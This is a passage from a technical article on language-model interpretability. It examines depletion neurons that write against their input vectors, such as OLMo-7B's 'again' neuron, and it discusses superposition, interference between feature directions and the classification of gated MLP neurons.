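Research on other models gives some reason to doubt that weak activations matter much. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with layers that use only some of their neurons for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those layers on each pass raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. But fewer than a third of the "again" neuron's activations are positive, so its strongest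 supporting cases could still fall in its own top 3%. Tigges and colleagues also discuss using "double-negative activations" to restore reasoning, so their overall result doesn't rule out a role for weak activations of this kind.

When both readings are positive, the neuron raises the score of "again" for no obvious reason. The largest of these activations, 3.48, was on "door" in a passage about the areas of a doorjamb, and the next token was "often". The second largest was on the last part of "volcanoes", followed by "body". Gerstner and Schütze hypothesize that the stream sometimes ends up near "minus again" because the directions of unrelated concepts overlap with it, and that the neuron adds "again" to cancel this accidental component. When the gate is closed and the input value is positive, they find no pattern and offer no specific explanation.

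Gerstner and Schütze explain this neuron's apparent conflict with the provisional prediction differently in each context. Before "meanwhile", the neuron may be suppressing a word that resembles the right one. On "door", it may be removing a component unrelated to the text. After "once", there is no conflict, because the neuron supports a word that the model already rates as likely. Only the explanation for "once" follows directly from the recorded signs. The other two concern the purpose of the neuron's output, and the examples alone can't confirm them.

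### How the two readings can disagree

The published cosines are enough to show how one reading vector can indicate that "again" is present while the other indicates that it is absent, even though both point roughly toward "minus again".

The lengths of w_gate and w_in don't affect the signs of g and i, so we can set both lengths to 1. Two perpendicular axes then describe everything that the neuron reads. One runs along the sum of the two reading vectors, and the other along their difference, w_gate − w_in. The sum lies halfway between the vectors, about 22 degrees from each. In these coordinates,

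w_gate = (0.926, 0.377)

w_in = (0.926, −0.377)

If the stream's coordinates are a along the sum and b along the difference, the readings are

g = 0.926a + 0.377b

i = 0.926a − 0.377b

The stream has thousands of other dimensions, but they don't affect either reading. The readings have opposite signs when 0.377|b| is larger than 0.926|a|, that is, when the stream's component along the difference is more than about 2.5 times as large as its component along the sum. A positive b then opens the gate and makes the input value negative, and a negative b does the reverse.

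The two axes are related very differently to the word itself. The cosine between w_out and the sum is −0.85, so a negative a means that the stream contains a good deal of "again". The cosine between w_out and the difference is only 0.18. A stream can therefore move far along the difference without gaining or losing much of the "again" direction, and this movement can change whether the neuron supports or suppresses the word. Two invented streams with the same a show the effect:

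| Stream (a, b) | g | i | Activation | Effect on "again" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | −0.55 | −1.30 | 0.26 | raises its score |
| (−1, 4) | 0.58 | −2.43 | −0.90 | lowers its score |

Both streams contain "again", in amounts of 1.03 and 1.55 when measured along w_out, with its length also set to 1. The neuron suppresses the word in the stream that contains more of it. It supports "again" when b is small compared with a, but when b is large and positive, the gate opens and the neuron subtracts the word. The weights are the same in both cases, and the result depends on a part of the stream that has little to do with "again".

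This calculation shows what the weights permit, but not what the difference axis represents in OLMo-7B. Whenever the gate is open and the input value is negative, b must be large compared with a, including in the cases before "meanwhile" and "instead". Multiplying w_gate − w_in by the output matrix to see which tokens score highest would be a useful check. If the top tokens were adverbs of this kind, it would be more convincing that the neuron separates "again" from similar words. If they were unrelated, the contexts before "meanwhile" might be where several unrelated influences happen to push b highest.

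### What the frequencies imply about the stream

The frequencies show that the stream usually leans in a particular direction. If streams were evenly spread, the signs would differ in about a quarter of cases, as calculated earlier, and half of those, about 12% of all cases, would combine an open gate with a negative input value. The recorded share is 67.7%. Both readings would be negative in about 38% of cases under an even spread, but the recorded share is 17.34%.

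The recorded share of streams with an open gate and a negative input value (positive g and negative i) is 67.7%, which means the streams can't be balanced around zero. If each stream were exactly as common as its opposite, this combination would be as common as a closed gate with a positive input value, because reversing a stream reverses both readings. Neither could then exceed 50%, even if the streams clustered along a few favored directions, so an uneven spread alone can't explain the difference.

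The average input and gate values don't have to be very far from zero. The input value is negative on about 85% of tokens, and the gate value is positive on between 68% and 83%, depending on how the remaining 15% divides. If both values were normally distributed, the average input value would be about one standard deviation below zero, and the average gate value between about 0.5 and 0.9 standard deviations above it. These estimates are rough because the values may not be normally distributed. Kong and colleagues found neurons in other models whose gate values are far from normal.

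A negative input value is weak evidence that the model is considering "again", because the input is negative on 85% of tokens and "again" is a plausible next word at very few of them. The neuron treats positive and negative inputs differently, but zero isn't its typical input. A stream can therefore contain some "again" along w_in and still contain less of it than average.

This neuron, then, usually suppresses "again" mildly. When the stream moves further toward the word along both reading vectors, the gate value falls from its usual positive level to below zero, and the neuron switches to supporting the word weakly. In this description, most of the benefit to "again" after "once" may come from the suppression ending, with the small positive activation adding a little more. The recorded frequencies and examples fit this description but don't establish it. Establishing it would require tracking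 g and i as "again" became gradually more likely in otherwise similar contexts.

Other gated neurons also favor one sign when their gate is open. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose activation is always negative when its gate is open, so it subtracts its output vector. This promotes "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the Gospel of John. The negative sign is a matter of convention, but under either convention the input value has the same sign whenever the gate is open. The imbalance is weaker in the "again" neuron, which mostly lowers a word's score when its gate is open.

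### A neuron for the word "these"

The same study includes a conditional depletion neuron, number 10900 in layer 29, whose output vector points toward "these". Its cosines are 0.4988 between w_gate and w_in, −0.4992 between w_gate and w_out, and −0.5775 between w_in and w_out. With a cutoff of 0.49 instead of 0.5, it would count as a plain depletion neuron like the one for "again", so the two neurons' weights differ less sharply than their class names suggest.

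Here w_gate points toward "today" and "nowadays" and away from "these", and w_in points roughly opposite to w_out. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking, in which a neuron uses two very different reading vectors to test for one concept. In their simplest example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of about 0.71 with (1, 1). Both readings are positive for half of all possible directions when the two reading vectors are the same, a quarter when they are perpendicular, and a third when they are about 60 degrees apart, as in the "these" neuron. The narrower range lets a neuron respond more selectively, and Gerstner and Schütze suggest that this may explain why conditional neurons are more common than plain ones.

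The "these" neuron fired most strongly, at 12.79, after a remark that social media tools "change and come and go at the drop of a hat". In both readings, "these" was absent and words such as "today" were present, and the neuron added "these". The actual next token was a full stop, but "these days" would also have fit. The conflict is easy to understand if the provisional prediction leans toward "today" and the neuron promotes the first word of "these days", which means nearly the same thing. Two more layers follow, so later components could have weakened the effect.

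The "these" neuron has its strongest and most interpretable activations when both readings are positive, whereas the "again" neuron fires without an obvious pattern in that case. The "these" neuron's strongest activation of the opposite sign was only −2.18, in a French sentence about the color of a dress, so its largest activation in one direction was about six times its largest in the other. For the "again" neuron the ratio was about 1.5, the lowest among the six neurons in the case studies. Both neurons' output vectors point against their input vectors, but the "these" neuron mainly promotes its word, while the "again" neuron suppresses its word most of the time.

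## Why the directions for different words overlap

Gerstner and Schütze attribute the "again" neuron's response to "door" to overlap between the directions of unrelated concepts. Whether this is plausible depends on how large such overlaps are.

### More concepts than dimensions

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 tokens or more, and a model presumably also represents things that aren't tokens, such as the language of a text. If each of these has its own direction, some of the directions must overlap.

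Suppose the stream x is a sum of such directions, each of length 1 and multiplied by the strength f of its concept. The reading along the "again" direction is then

d_again · x = f_again + Σ (d_again · d_j) × f_j

where the sum runs over all the other concepts j. Only the first term comes from "again". The rest is interference, which vanishes if every other concept in the stream lies at right angles to "again".

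In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used the term "superposition" to describe a network representing more features (any properties it represents) than it has dimensions. They trained small ReLU networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. When each feature was rarely present, the networks kept more features than they had dimensions, but the features interfered somewhat with one another.

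*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, works through the smallest case. Two features are each present independently with probability p, and the network stores both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. It reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This fails only when both are present and cancel out, so the average squared error is 2p². A network that stored one feature perfectly and always treated the other as absent would have an error of p. If p is 1%, storing both features in one number makes the error fifty times smaller.

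Without the ReLU, the presence of the second feature would look like a negative amount of the first, and no linear readout could explain more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features were. The same problem arises with three features spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only one is present, with strength 2, the readings are 2, −1 and −1, and a ReLU turns the two negative readings into zero. The stream points away from the two absent features only because the third is present. A gated neuron applies no ReLU to its input value i, so an accidental negative reading goes straight into the activation.

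Since 2022, researchers have kept the basic idea but wanted stronger evidence for it. The definition used by Shi and colleagues requires that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder recover every feature to a stated accuracy. A neuron that responds to several concepts isn't enough to meet it. Rotating two perpendicular features by 45 degrees makes two neurons respond to both, although the features still don't overlap. Random initialization can also produce such neurons in networks with more dimensions than they need. Some quantities in language models also seem to lie along curves or need several dimensions, so a single direction per concept is only an approximation.

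*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies how width affects the toy model from 2022. In narrow networks, only some features have vectors of appreciable length. As the width increases, the network goes through a continuous transition, after which every feature has a vector and the error falls in inverse proportion to the width.

It is less clear how far trained networks can also compute with features in superposition. According to Shi and colleagues, a 2025 experiment seemed to show 50 ReLU neurons computing 100 functions, but a 2026 follow-up found that the advantage disappeared when an unintended linear mixture of the inputs was removed from the task. Another 2026 experiment did get neurons to share the computation, by training on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. The directions overlap either way, because storing many features is enough to cause it.

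### The size of the overlaps in 4,096 dimensions

The estimates below are based on the typical cosine between two random unit vectors, which is about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. If we rotate the coordinate system so that the first vector lies along an axis, the cosine equals the second vector's coordinate on that axis. The squares of the second vector's 4,096 coordinates add up to 1, so they average 1/4,096, and a typical coordinate is about 1/64, or 0.016.

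| Random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Typical cosine between two vectors | 0.016 |
| Largest cosine between one vector and 50,000 others | 0.07 |
| Largest cosine among all pairs of 50,000 vectors | 0.10 |
| Typical reading that 100 unrelated vectors produce together | 0.16 |

Choosing the directions deliberately could make their average overlap only slightly smaller than choosing them at random. A classical bound, which Shi and colleagues review, gives the smallest possible total of squared overlaps. For 50,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, it implies a root-mean-square cosine of at least 0.0150, compared with 0.0156 for random vectors.

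Far more directions fit if small overlaps are allowed. The chance that two random directions have a cosine above a given threshold falls very quickly as the threshold rises. By a simple estimate, about 120,000 random directions fit before we should expect any pair to exceed 0.1, and more than 10^18 fit if we allow cosines up to 0.2. So if directions only need to be nearly orthogonal, the number of possible concepts is almost unlimited in practice.

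Far fewer concepts can be present at the same time, because their overlaps add up. Suppose the stream contains 100 concepts of strength 1, none of them related to "again". Each contributes about 0.016 to the reading along "again", with a random sign. Many of these contributions cancel, so the typical total is √100/64, or about 0.16. If "again" were present with strength 1, its own contribution would be about 6.4 times as large. With 1,000 unrelated concepts, the total would be about 0.5 and the ratio only 2.

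The width needed to read features back follows the same pattern. Shi and colleagues report that if one linear map must recover every combination of a fixed number of active features to within a set error, the required width grows roughly with the square of the number of active features, but only with the logarithm of the number of possible features. Doubling the number of active features therefore takes about four times the width, while squaring the number of possible features only about doubles it.

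### How real token directions differ from random ones

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured the overlaps between token directions in OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They scaled each row of the output matrix to length 1 and averaged the squared cosines between rows. The average fell roughly in proportion to 1/width, as it would for random directions. They also predicted that the part of the loss that depends on model size would fall as 1/width. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. Shi and colleagues point out that this match doesn't show that interference causes the loss to scale this way.

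An average over more than a billion pairs can stay low even if a few related words overlap strongly. If ten of 50,000 tokens had a cosine of 0.5 with "again", more than thirty times the typical random value, the mean squared cosine for "again" would rise only from about 0.00024 to 0.00029. So the measurement by Liu and colleagues is compatible with tight clusters of related words, such as "again" and "Again", and the neuron's output vector resembles both of these.

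Training can produce such clusters because they help the network. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of the words that occur in passages of internet text. Some words tend to occur together, unlike the features in most toy models. The networks gave these words overlapping directions, so that interference from each word helped to reconstruct the others, while ReLUs still removed false positives. This overlap was more common in networks trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and it produced clusters of words with related meanings.

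*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which the overlap reflects how concepts relate. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) similarly argues that overlaps may carry meaning, and notes that adjusting one feature in a language model often changes others. If "again" overlaps with "meanwhile" because they occur in similar positions, the overlap is structural, and a stream that contains "meanwhile" will also contain some "again". The explanation for "door" requires the overlap to be incidental.

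Token directions can also share components. If every row of W_U contained the same vector, a stream pointing along it would raise all the scores equally and leave the probabilities unchanged. Real rows share components less evenly, which can distort the lists of words that researchers attach to a neuron. Oh and colleagues therefore make their lists from the full W_U and again after removing its one, four or eight leading directions, along which the rows have most of their length.

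Streams can also share components, and one present in most streams could explain why the "again" neuron's input value is negative on about 85% of tokens. Many small accidental overlaps with random signs can explain why the value varies between unrelated contexts, but they should make it positive about as often as negative.

### Removing what is there by accident

Gerstner and Schütze hypothesize that the neuron shrinks an accidental "minus again". It could do this without detecting whether the "minus again" is accidental, because a depletion neuron shrinks whatever it reads when its gate is open.

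An effect of this size could plausibly arise by chance. After normalization, a stream with 4,096 dimensions has a length of about 64, so its reading along a random direction of length 1 is typically about 1. Among 20 million independent random readings, the largest would exceed 5. The stream on "door" produced the neuron's largest activation in a sample of 20 million tokens, so it could be one of these rare extremes. If it is, we wouldn't expect it to resemble other strong cases. But the lack of a pattern is weak evidence, because we would also see none if the neuron responded to something real that people don't recognize.

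If the neuron shrank every reading by the same factor, it would weaken real signs of "again" as much as accidental ones. The gate can prevent this. This example assumes that w_gate and w_in are the same vector, which points away from "again", that w_in · w_out is −0.4, as in the earlier examples, and that the scale of the unnormalized stream can be ignored. If the gate and input readings are both 2, the stream contains "minus again", and the neuron reduces the input reading to about 0.59. If both are −2, the stream contains "again", and the input reading changes only to about −2.19. The neuron removes most of the "minus again" component and slightly strengthens the "again" component, much as a ReLU in the toy models removes negative readings and keeps positive ones.

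The hypothesis is weakest in explaining why removing "minus again" would help in the last layer. Only the output matrix uses the result there, and lowering the score of a word that was already very unlikely changes almost nothing. The token after "door" was "often", so raising the score of "again" there didn't help. An accidental negative component significantly harms the prediction only where "again" is a plausible next token. Removal could be more useful in an earlier layer, because later neurons also use the residual stream.

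An accidental *positive* component does more harm than a negative one, because softmax exponentiates the scores. Adding 5 to a word's score multiplies its odds by about 148, which raises a probability of 0.001% to about 0.15%. The same hypothesis might therefore explain the neuron's most common behavior better than its behavior on "door". On about two thirds of tokens, the neuron subtracts "again" from a stream that contains some of it along w_in, usually where the word isn't a plausible continuation. Gerstner and Schütze apply their hypothesis only to cases where both readings are positive, so this explanation extends it.

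Work on toy networks shows that corrections of this general kind can be useful. Some networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* computed the absolute values of their inputs with too few neurons to give each input its own. According to Shi and colleagues, one neuron in such a network can wrongly excite an unrelated output while another inhibits it, and the final ReLU removes any negative remainder. They also describe a 2024 theoretical design for networks that compute in many steps, which places a correction layer after each step so that small errors don't accumulate. A neuron that writes against its own input could make such corrections, though they don't require one.

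Researchers could test the hypothesis on the "door" example. Since the stream is a sum, they could split its "minus again" component into contributions from the token's initial vector and from every earlier attention block and neuron. Under the hypothesis, these should be many small contributions from parts of the model with other functions. If most of the component came from one part that regularly writes "minus again", the hypothesis would be wrong for this case. Researchers could then switch the neuron off only in such contexts and see whether the model's predictions get worse. In 2025, Gerstner and Schütze left ablation experiments for future work and described their interpretations as possible rather than definitive explanations.

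### Checking one concept with two readings

Double checking, seen earlier in the "these" neuron, could prevent some accidental firings. If two reading vectors are perpendicular and each has a cosine of 0.71 with a concept's direction, they narrow the region of positive activation from half of a plane to a quadrant. Two perpendicular vectors can't both have a cosine above 0.71 with the same direction, in any number of dimensions, because their squared cosines with it can't add up to more than 1.

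Using two readings instead of one reduces false responses to interference. Suppose random interference has a standard deviation of 1. A detector that responds when a single reading along the concept's direction exceeds 3 would respond falsely about once in 740 cases. With two perpendicular readings, each with a cosine of 0.71 to the concept, a concept of strength 3 gives 2.12 on both, so the detector can use a threshold of 2.12 for each. Random interference exceeds both thresholds only about once in 3,500 cases, which makes false responses nearly five times rarer. Real neurons multiply the two readings and have no sharp thresholds, but they benefit in a similar way because interference usually won't produce two large positive readings at once.

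However, double checking only restricts where a gated neuron adds its output vector. If the gate is open and the input value is negative, the neuron subtracts the vector, possibly with a large weight, so a false match on the gate alone can still disturb the residual stream. Double checking is therefore most useful when this subtraction is harmless or also helps.

Gerstner and Schütze also found double checking outside depletion neurons. Neuron 9766 in layer 28 of OLMo-7B promotes "well" when both reading vectors indicate that "well" is already present, and it fired most strongly on "Oh" just before ", well". Neuron 4180 in layer 29 promotes "there", and its two reading vectors respond to different aspects of an expected reference to a place. It fired most strongly on "here or".

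The evidence for double checking is that both reading vectors resemble the same concept. A cosine of 0.71 would be about 45 times the typical value for random vectors, and even much smaller similarities would be unlikely to occur twice by chance. Perpendicular reading vectors alone are not a sign of double checking, because any two unrelated vectors in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular.

### Accidental connections in a small language model

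*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies how overlapping directions affect the connections between a network's parts. If one component writes along a direction that overlaps with the direction another component reads, the two are connected even if the connection serves no purpose. In the toy model, a connection's effect on the loss showed whether it belonged to the intended computation.

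In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such connections in a model trained on real text. Their one-layer transformer had a 256-dimensional stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. It used plain ReLU neurons and no normalization, which makes the connections easier to calculate. Two random directions in 256 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.06, four times the value in 4,096 dimensions, so interference should be easier to find.

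They first replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a separately trained network that approximates the MLP's output using 4,096 more interpretable features. Then they calculated the direct effects of tokens, positions and features on one another, on attention and on the final scores. This gave about 331 million "virtual weights", over a hundred times as many as the model's actual parameters. The researchers measured two things:

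- Effectiveness is the size of a weight's effect on the model's output probabilities, whether good or bad.
- Helpfulness is the average rise in the prediction loss when they remove the weight. A negative value means that the weight makes predictions worse.

The effectiveness of a weight w that leads directly to a token's score is ½w² times the average of s²p(1 − p), where s is the strength of the source and p is the token's predicted probability. A large weight can therefore be ineffective if it promotes a token that is never plausible when the source is active. For the same reason, accidentally suppressing "again" does little harm after "door", where "again" is already unlikely.

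The clearest example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model correctly predicted "E", but the largest direct weight from "IN" promoted "utions". That token never followed "IN" in the training data, so the weight could only make predictions worse. It was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths in the model lowered the score of "utions" enough to make it implausible.

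Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Most of the virtual weights had very little effect. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, from about 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the total benefit from helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm from harmful ones. But about 48% of the sampled weights had a positive average helpfulness, so removing interference would still leave a very large number of connections to interpret.

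This is good evidence that training leaves accidental connections in place and that other parts of the model can outweigh them. Turner and colleagues didn't compare neurons' input and output vectors, though, so we don't know whether depletion neurons helped outweigh these connections. The "utions" example shows that a model can also suppress a bad prediction by correcting it through several paths.

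In another example, inhibition prevents a false response. One transcoder feature was active on line breaks in lists of code declarations, but its strongest negative weights came from other whitespace tokens. The feature received about as much support through attention on those tokens as it did on line breaks. The negative weights raised the amount of support needed to activate it there, so it stayed mostly inactive.

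### Images that excite and inhibit a unit at once

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, had earlier examined this role of inhibition in image classifiers. They argue against looking only at the images that produce the most negative response, because a ReLU turns every negative response into zero, so training doesn't favor more negative responses over less negative ones. Inhibition matters when something else in the same image would otherwise activate the feature. A feature for bananas, for example, might need negative weights to keep it from responding to a duck's bill.

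To find such cases, Hamblin and colleagues estimated how much each unit in an earlier layer contributed to a feature's response by multiplying the unit's activation by the response's sensitivity to it. They summed the positive and negative contributions separately. In "maximally tense" images, both totals are large. The researchers examined a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detects curves with a particular orientation. Some tense images contained one curve that excited the unit and another, elsewhere in the image, that inhibited it. In others, the excitation and inhibition came from the same spot. Without the negative weights, the unit would have responded wrongly to such images.

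The vision study concerns separate units that inhibit a later feature, whereas a depletion neuron writes against a direction that it also reads. But the study supports the more general idea behind Gerstner and Schütze's hypothesis, that a network may need negative contributions even where the final response is close to zero.

The purpose of a neuron's excitatory and inhibitory contributions is hard to establish. Hamblin and colleagues trained toy networks to compute the absolute values of six independent inputs, which takes twelve hidden neurons to do exactly. With twelve, each input affected only its own output. With fewer, inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs. Another toy network, which computed whether exactly one of two inputs was on, needed inhibition even when it had enough neurons. Both kinds of network produced the same pattern of simultaneous excitation and inhibition,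 but the first used it to correct interference when short of neurons, while the second used it to compute the intended function.

In a large classifier, nobody knows each unit's intended function in advance, so the test for interference was indirect. If tense images, which strongly excite and inhibit a unit at once, reflected what each unit detects, different units should have different ones. For 20 random units in each layer of InceptionV1, the images that activated them most were almost all different, but in deeper layers the same images tended to be tense for many units. This suggests much of the opposing excitation and inhibition in those layers comes from superposition. A similar comparison could help with depletion neurons. If many neurons for unrelated words made large corrections on the same tokens, such as "door", interference would be a more likely explanation than a hidden connection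 between "door" and "again".

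## How common depletion neurons are and how training forms them

Gerstner and Schütze chose the "again" neuron partly because its weights are easy to interpret, so we can't use it to estimate how common such neurons are. About 4% of the neurons in OLMo-7B-0424 write strongly against their input vectors by Gerstner and Schütze's cutoff, but Oh and colleagues found that 83% of the neurons in three models they trained counteract whatever activates them. The figures differ partly because the studies used different cutoffs and models, and partly because the gate can reverse the effect expected from a neuron's weights.

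### Six classes of gated neurons

Gerstner and Schütze sort gated neurons by two cosines. The cosine between w_in and w_out shows whether a neuron writes along its input vector, against it or in some other direction, with cutoffs at 0.5 and −0.5. Only the absolute value of the cosine between w_gate and w_out matters, because reversing both w_in and w_out flips its sign without changing what the neuron does. The table shows the six resulting classes and their counts in OLMo-7B-0424.

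| Class | cos(w_in, w_out) | Size of cos(w_gate, w_out) | Typical | Atypical | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 243 | 604 | 0.24% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 12,439 | 44 | 3.5% |
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 24 | 236 | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 121,673 | 674 | 34.7% |
| Proportional change | between −0.5 and 0.5 | above 0.5 | 23,814 | 128 | 6.8% |
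| Orthogonal output | between −0.5 and 0.5 | below 0.5 | 192,377 | none | 54.6% |

A proportional change neuron writes along its gate vector by an amount that depends on a different input vector. Suppose the gate and output vectors both point toward "review", and the input vector responds to signs that a verb comes next. When "review" is present in the residual stream, the neuron adds more of it if a verb is likely and subtracts some if a verb is unlikely. An orthogonal output neuron writes in a direction that is not similar to its gate vector or its input vector.

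Most of the model's depletion neurons, 604 of 847, are atypical because the angle between their reading vectors, w_gate and w_in, is unexpected. These vectors can be at right angles, although one would expect them to lie along the same line because w_out lies roughly along the same line as each of them. For example, if they are at right angles and w_out is halfway between w_gate and the reverse of w_in, its cosines with w_gate and w_in are 0.71 and −0.71, and both pass the cutoff. The "again" neuron is one of the 243 typical ones.

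Across both depletion classes, 13,330 of the model's 352,256 neurons have an input-output cosine below −0.5. Chance can't explain this, since a cosine of −0.5 is about 32 times the typical size for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The two enrichment classes still contain about nine times as many neurons as the two depletion classes.

### Twelve models, layer by layer

Gerstner and Schütze classified every MLP neuron in twelve gated models with roughly 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their method uses only the weights and takes less than a minute per model. In all twelve, conditional enrichment neurons dominate the early-middle layers. The median cosine between a neuron's input vector w_in and its output vector w_out is positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones, so more than half of the neurons in those last layers have output vectors that point at least slightly against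 their input vectors.

Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, serves as the representative model. A quarter of its neurons belong to a class other than orthogonal output, and this share rises to as much as half in layers 7–11. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. The late layers have fewer neurons outside the orthogonal output class, and those are often proportional change or depletion neurons.

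Conditional depletion varies more between models. It is most common in the middle-to-late layers of the OLMo models, shortly after conditional enrichment peaks. In layer 9 of OLMo-1B's 16 layers, 1,418 of 8,192 neurons (17%) are conditional depletion neurons. Some other models have very few. The first layers also differ. In Yi-6B, 68% of first-layer neurons are conditional enrichment neurons, but the next layers have almost none.

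The class counts leave out weaker tendencies. When Gerstner and Schütze plotted neurons by their cosines, the orthogonal output neurons didn't form a cluster around zero. Many belonged to a large cluster whose input-output cosines were somewhat positive in most layers and somewhat negative in the last few. A neuron with a cosine of −0.3 isn't a depletion neuron by their cutoff, but it still removes a little of what it reads when its gate is open.

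Researchers have suggested that depletion neurons contribute to "residual sharpening", a proposed late stage of processing in which the model removes information that isn't needed to predict the next token. Depletion neurons are concentrated in late layers, which fits this idea, but counting them from the model's weights can't show how they help the model.

### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

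Gurnee and colleagues had earlier classified neurons by their output vectors (w_out) alone. They compared each neuron's w_out with every token's direction and looked at the shape of the resulting distribution.

- A prediction neuron raises the scores of a small set of tokens and leaves most others nearly unchanged. The distribution has high kurtosis and positive skew. One example promotes numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years.
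- A suppression neuron lowers the scores of a small set, such as tokens containing an opening parenthesis. The kurtosis is again high, but the skew is negative.
- A partition neuron raises one large group of tokens and lowers another, which gives the distribution a high variance. One example promotes tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

In five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds, prediction neurons became more common after about the middle layer, and suppression neurons outnumbered them in the final layers. Pythia models showed largely the same pattern. Suppression neurons were also active far more often when the next token was in the set they suppressed. Gurnee and colleagues think that these neurons respond when such a token is plausible but not certain, and that they make the final probabilities better calibrated. Depletion neurons raise a similar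 puzzle, but the definition of a suppression neuron doesn't restrict its input vector.

For gated neurons, which can subtract as much as they add, Gerstner and Schütze combined these labels with their guess about the usual sign of the activation. They multiplied the skew by the cosine between w_in and w_gate, and labeled a neuron as prediction if the product was positive and as suppression if it was negative. In OLMo-7B-0424, this gave the following labels:

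| Class, including atypical neurons | Prediction | Suppression | Partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion | 187 | 0 | 112 |
| Conditional depletion | 87 | 1 | 37 |
| All neurons in the model | 1,319 | 410 | 1,000 |

Depletion neurons can suppress words often. The "again" neuron lowers that word's score on most tokens, even though the rule classifies it as a prediction neuron because its skew and the cosine between w_in and w_gate are both positive.

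If we choose signs so that w_in and w_gate point broadly the same way, then in 274 of the 275 depletion and conditional depletion neurons labeled as prediction or suppression, w_out points toward the neuron's tokens and the input vectors point away from w_out. Gerstner and Schütze don't explain why the opposite arrangement is so rare.

Some depletion neurons mainly affect attention heads rather than individual words. A head often directs nearly all its attention to the first token of the text, which effectively switches it off. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that push heads toward this state. In OLMo-7B-0424, 21 neurons passed Gerstner and Schütze's cutoff for this role, and 17 of them are depletion neurons, although depletion neurons make up only 0.24% of the model's neurons. One of the 17, neuron 9996 in layer 30, appears from its weights to act on 15 heads in the last layer. It also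 lowers the scores of strange tokens when they are present and promotes common English words when those are absent.

### Older models and the frequency of open gates

Older models seem to show the reverse pattern, with depletion concentrated in early layers rather than late ones. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the neurons that were active on a very high share of tokens had output vectors pointing almost opposite to their input vectors, and Gurnee and colleagues found most of these neurons in the first quarter of the layers. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied the OPT models, which have ReLU neurons and 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In the early layers, they found neurons that respond to particular tokens or short sequences and remove information about the current token from the stream. They looked at when neurons were active and didn't compare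 input vectors with output vectors, so these may or may not be depletion neurons.

Oh and colleagues found that nearly all early plain neurons in web-text models with four to twelve layers had a negative dot product between w_in and w_out, except in the first layer of the deepest model. In the second half of the layers, between a quarter and a half of the dot products were positive. In the published GPT-2 small model, however, the share of negative dot products rose with depth. The most strongly negative cosines may still be in GPT-2's early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues saw them, but the contrast with gated models depends on whether one counts all negative cosines or only the large ones.

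In both plain and gated models, neurons with a more negative input-output cosine tend to be active more often. Using the records behind GLUScope, Gerstner and Schütze compared each neuron's cosine with the share of tokens on which its gate was open and reported a "strong negative correlation." Their paper doesn't give the size of the correlation. Their published code analyzes one layer at a time and has layer 15 of OLMo-7B-0424 selected. Gurnee and colleagues had found a similar relationship between the cosine and the frequency of positive activations in the plain models GPT-2 and Pythia.

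A neuron whose gate is open on most tokens, such as the "again" neuron, whose gate is open on at least two thirds of them, is unlikely to be a detector for one rare word. The correlation also means that neurons with positive cosines have closed gates more often, and a closed gate makes an enrichment neuron weaken what it reads. Inferring a layer's usual behavior from its weights is therefore risky.

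### Measuring how neurons respond to text

Oh and colleagues measured how neurons respond to real inputs. They trained plain GELU transformers with about 29, 124 and 405 million parameters on educational web pages, using at least three random seeds per size. They also examined published models.

At each position, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the stream would raise a neuron's activation fastest. They call this the neuron's effective reader. For a plain neuron it is w_in multiplied by the slope of GELU at the current reading, with an adjustment for normalization. They averaged this direction over a sample of positions to get a vector ū, and defined the neuron's pairing coordinate as

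m = ū · w_out = |ū| |w_out| cos θ

where θ is the angle between ū and w_out. Suppose a change in the stream raises the neuron's activation by a small amount. The neuron then adds slightly more of w_out, and m times that amount is how much the extra output would change the activation if the neuron read the stream again. If m is negative, the extra output works against the response that produced it, and the neuron is "opposed". If m is positive, the neuron is "amplifying".

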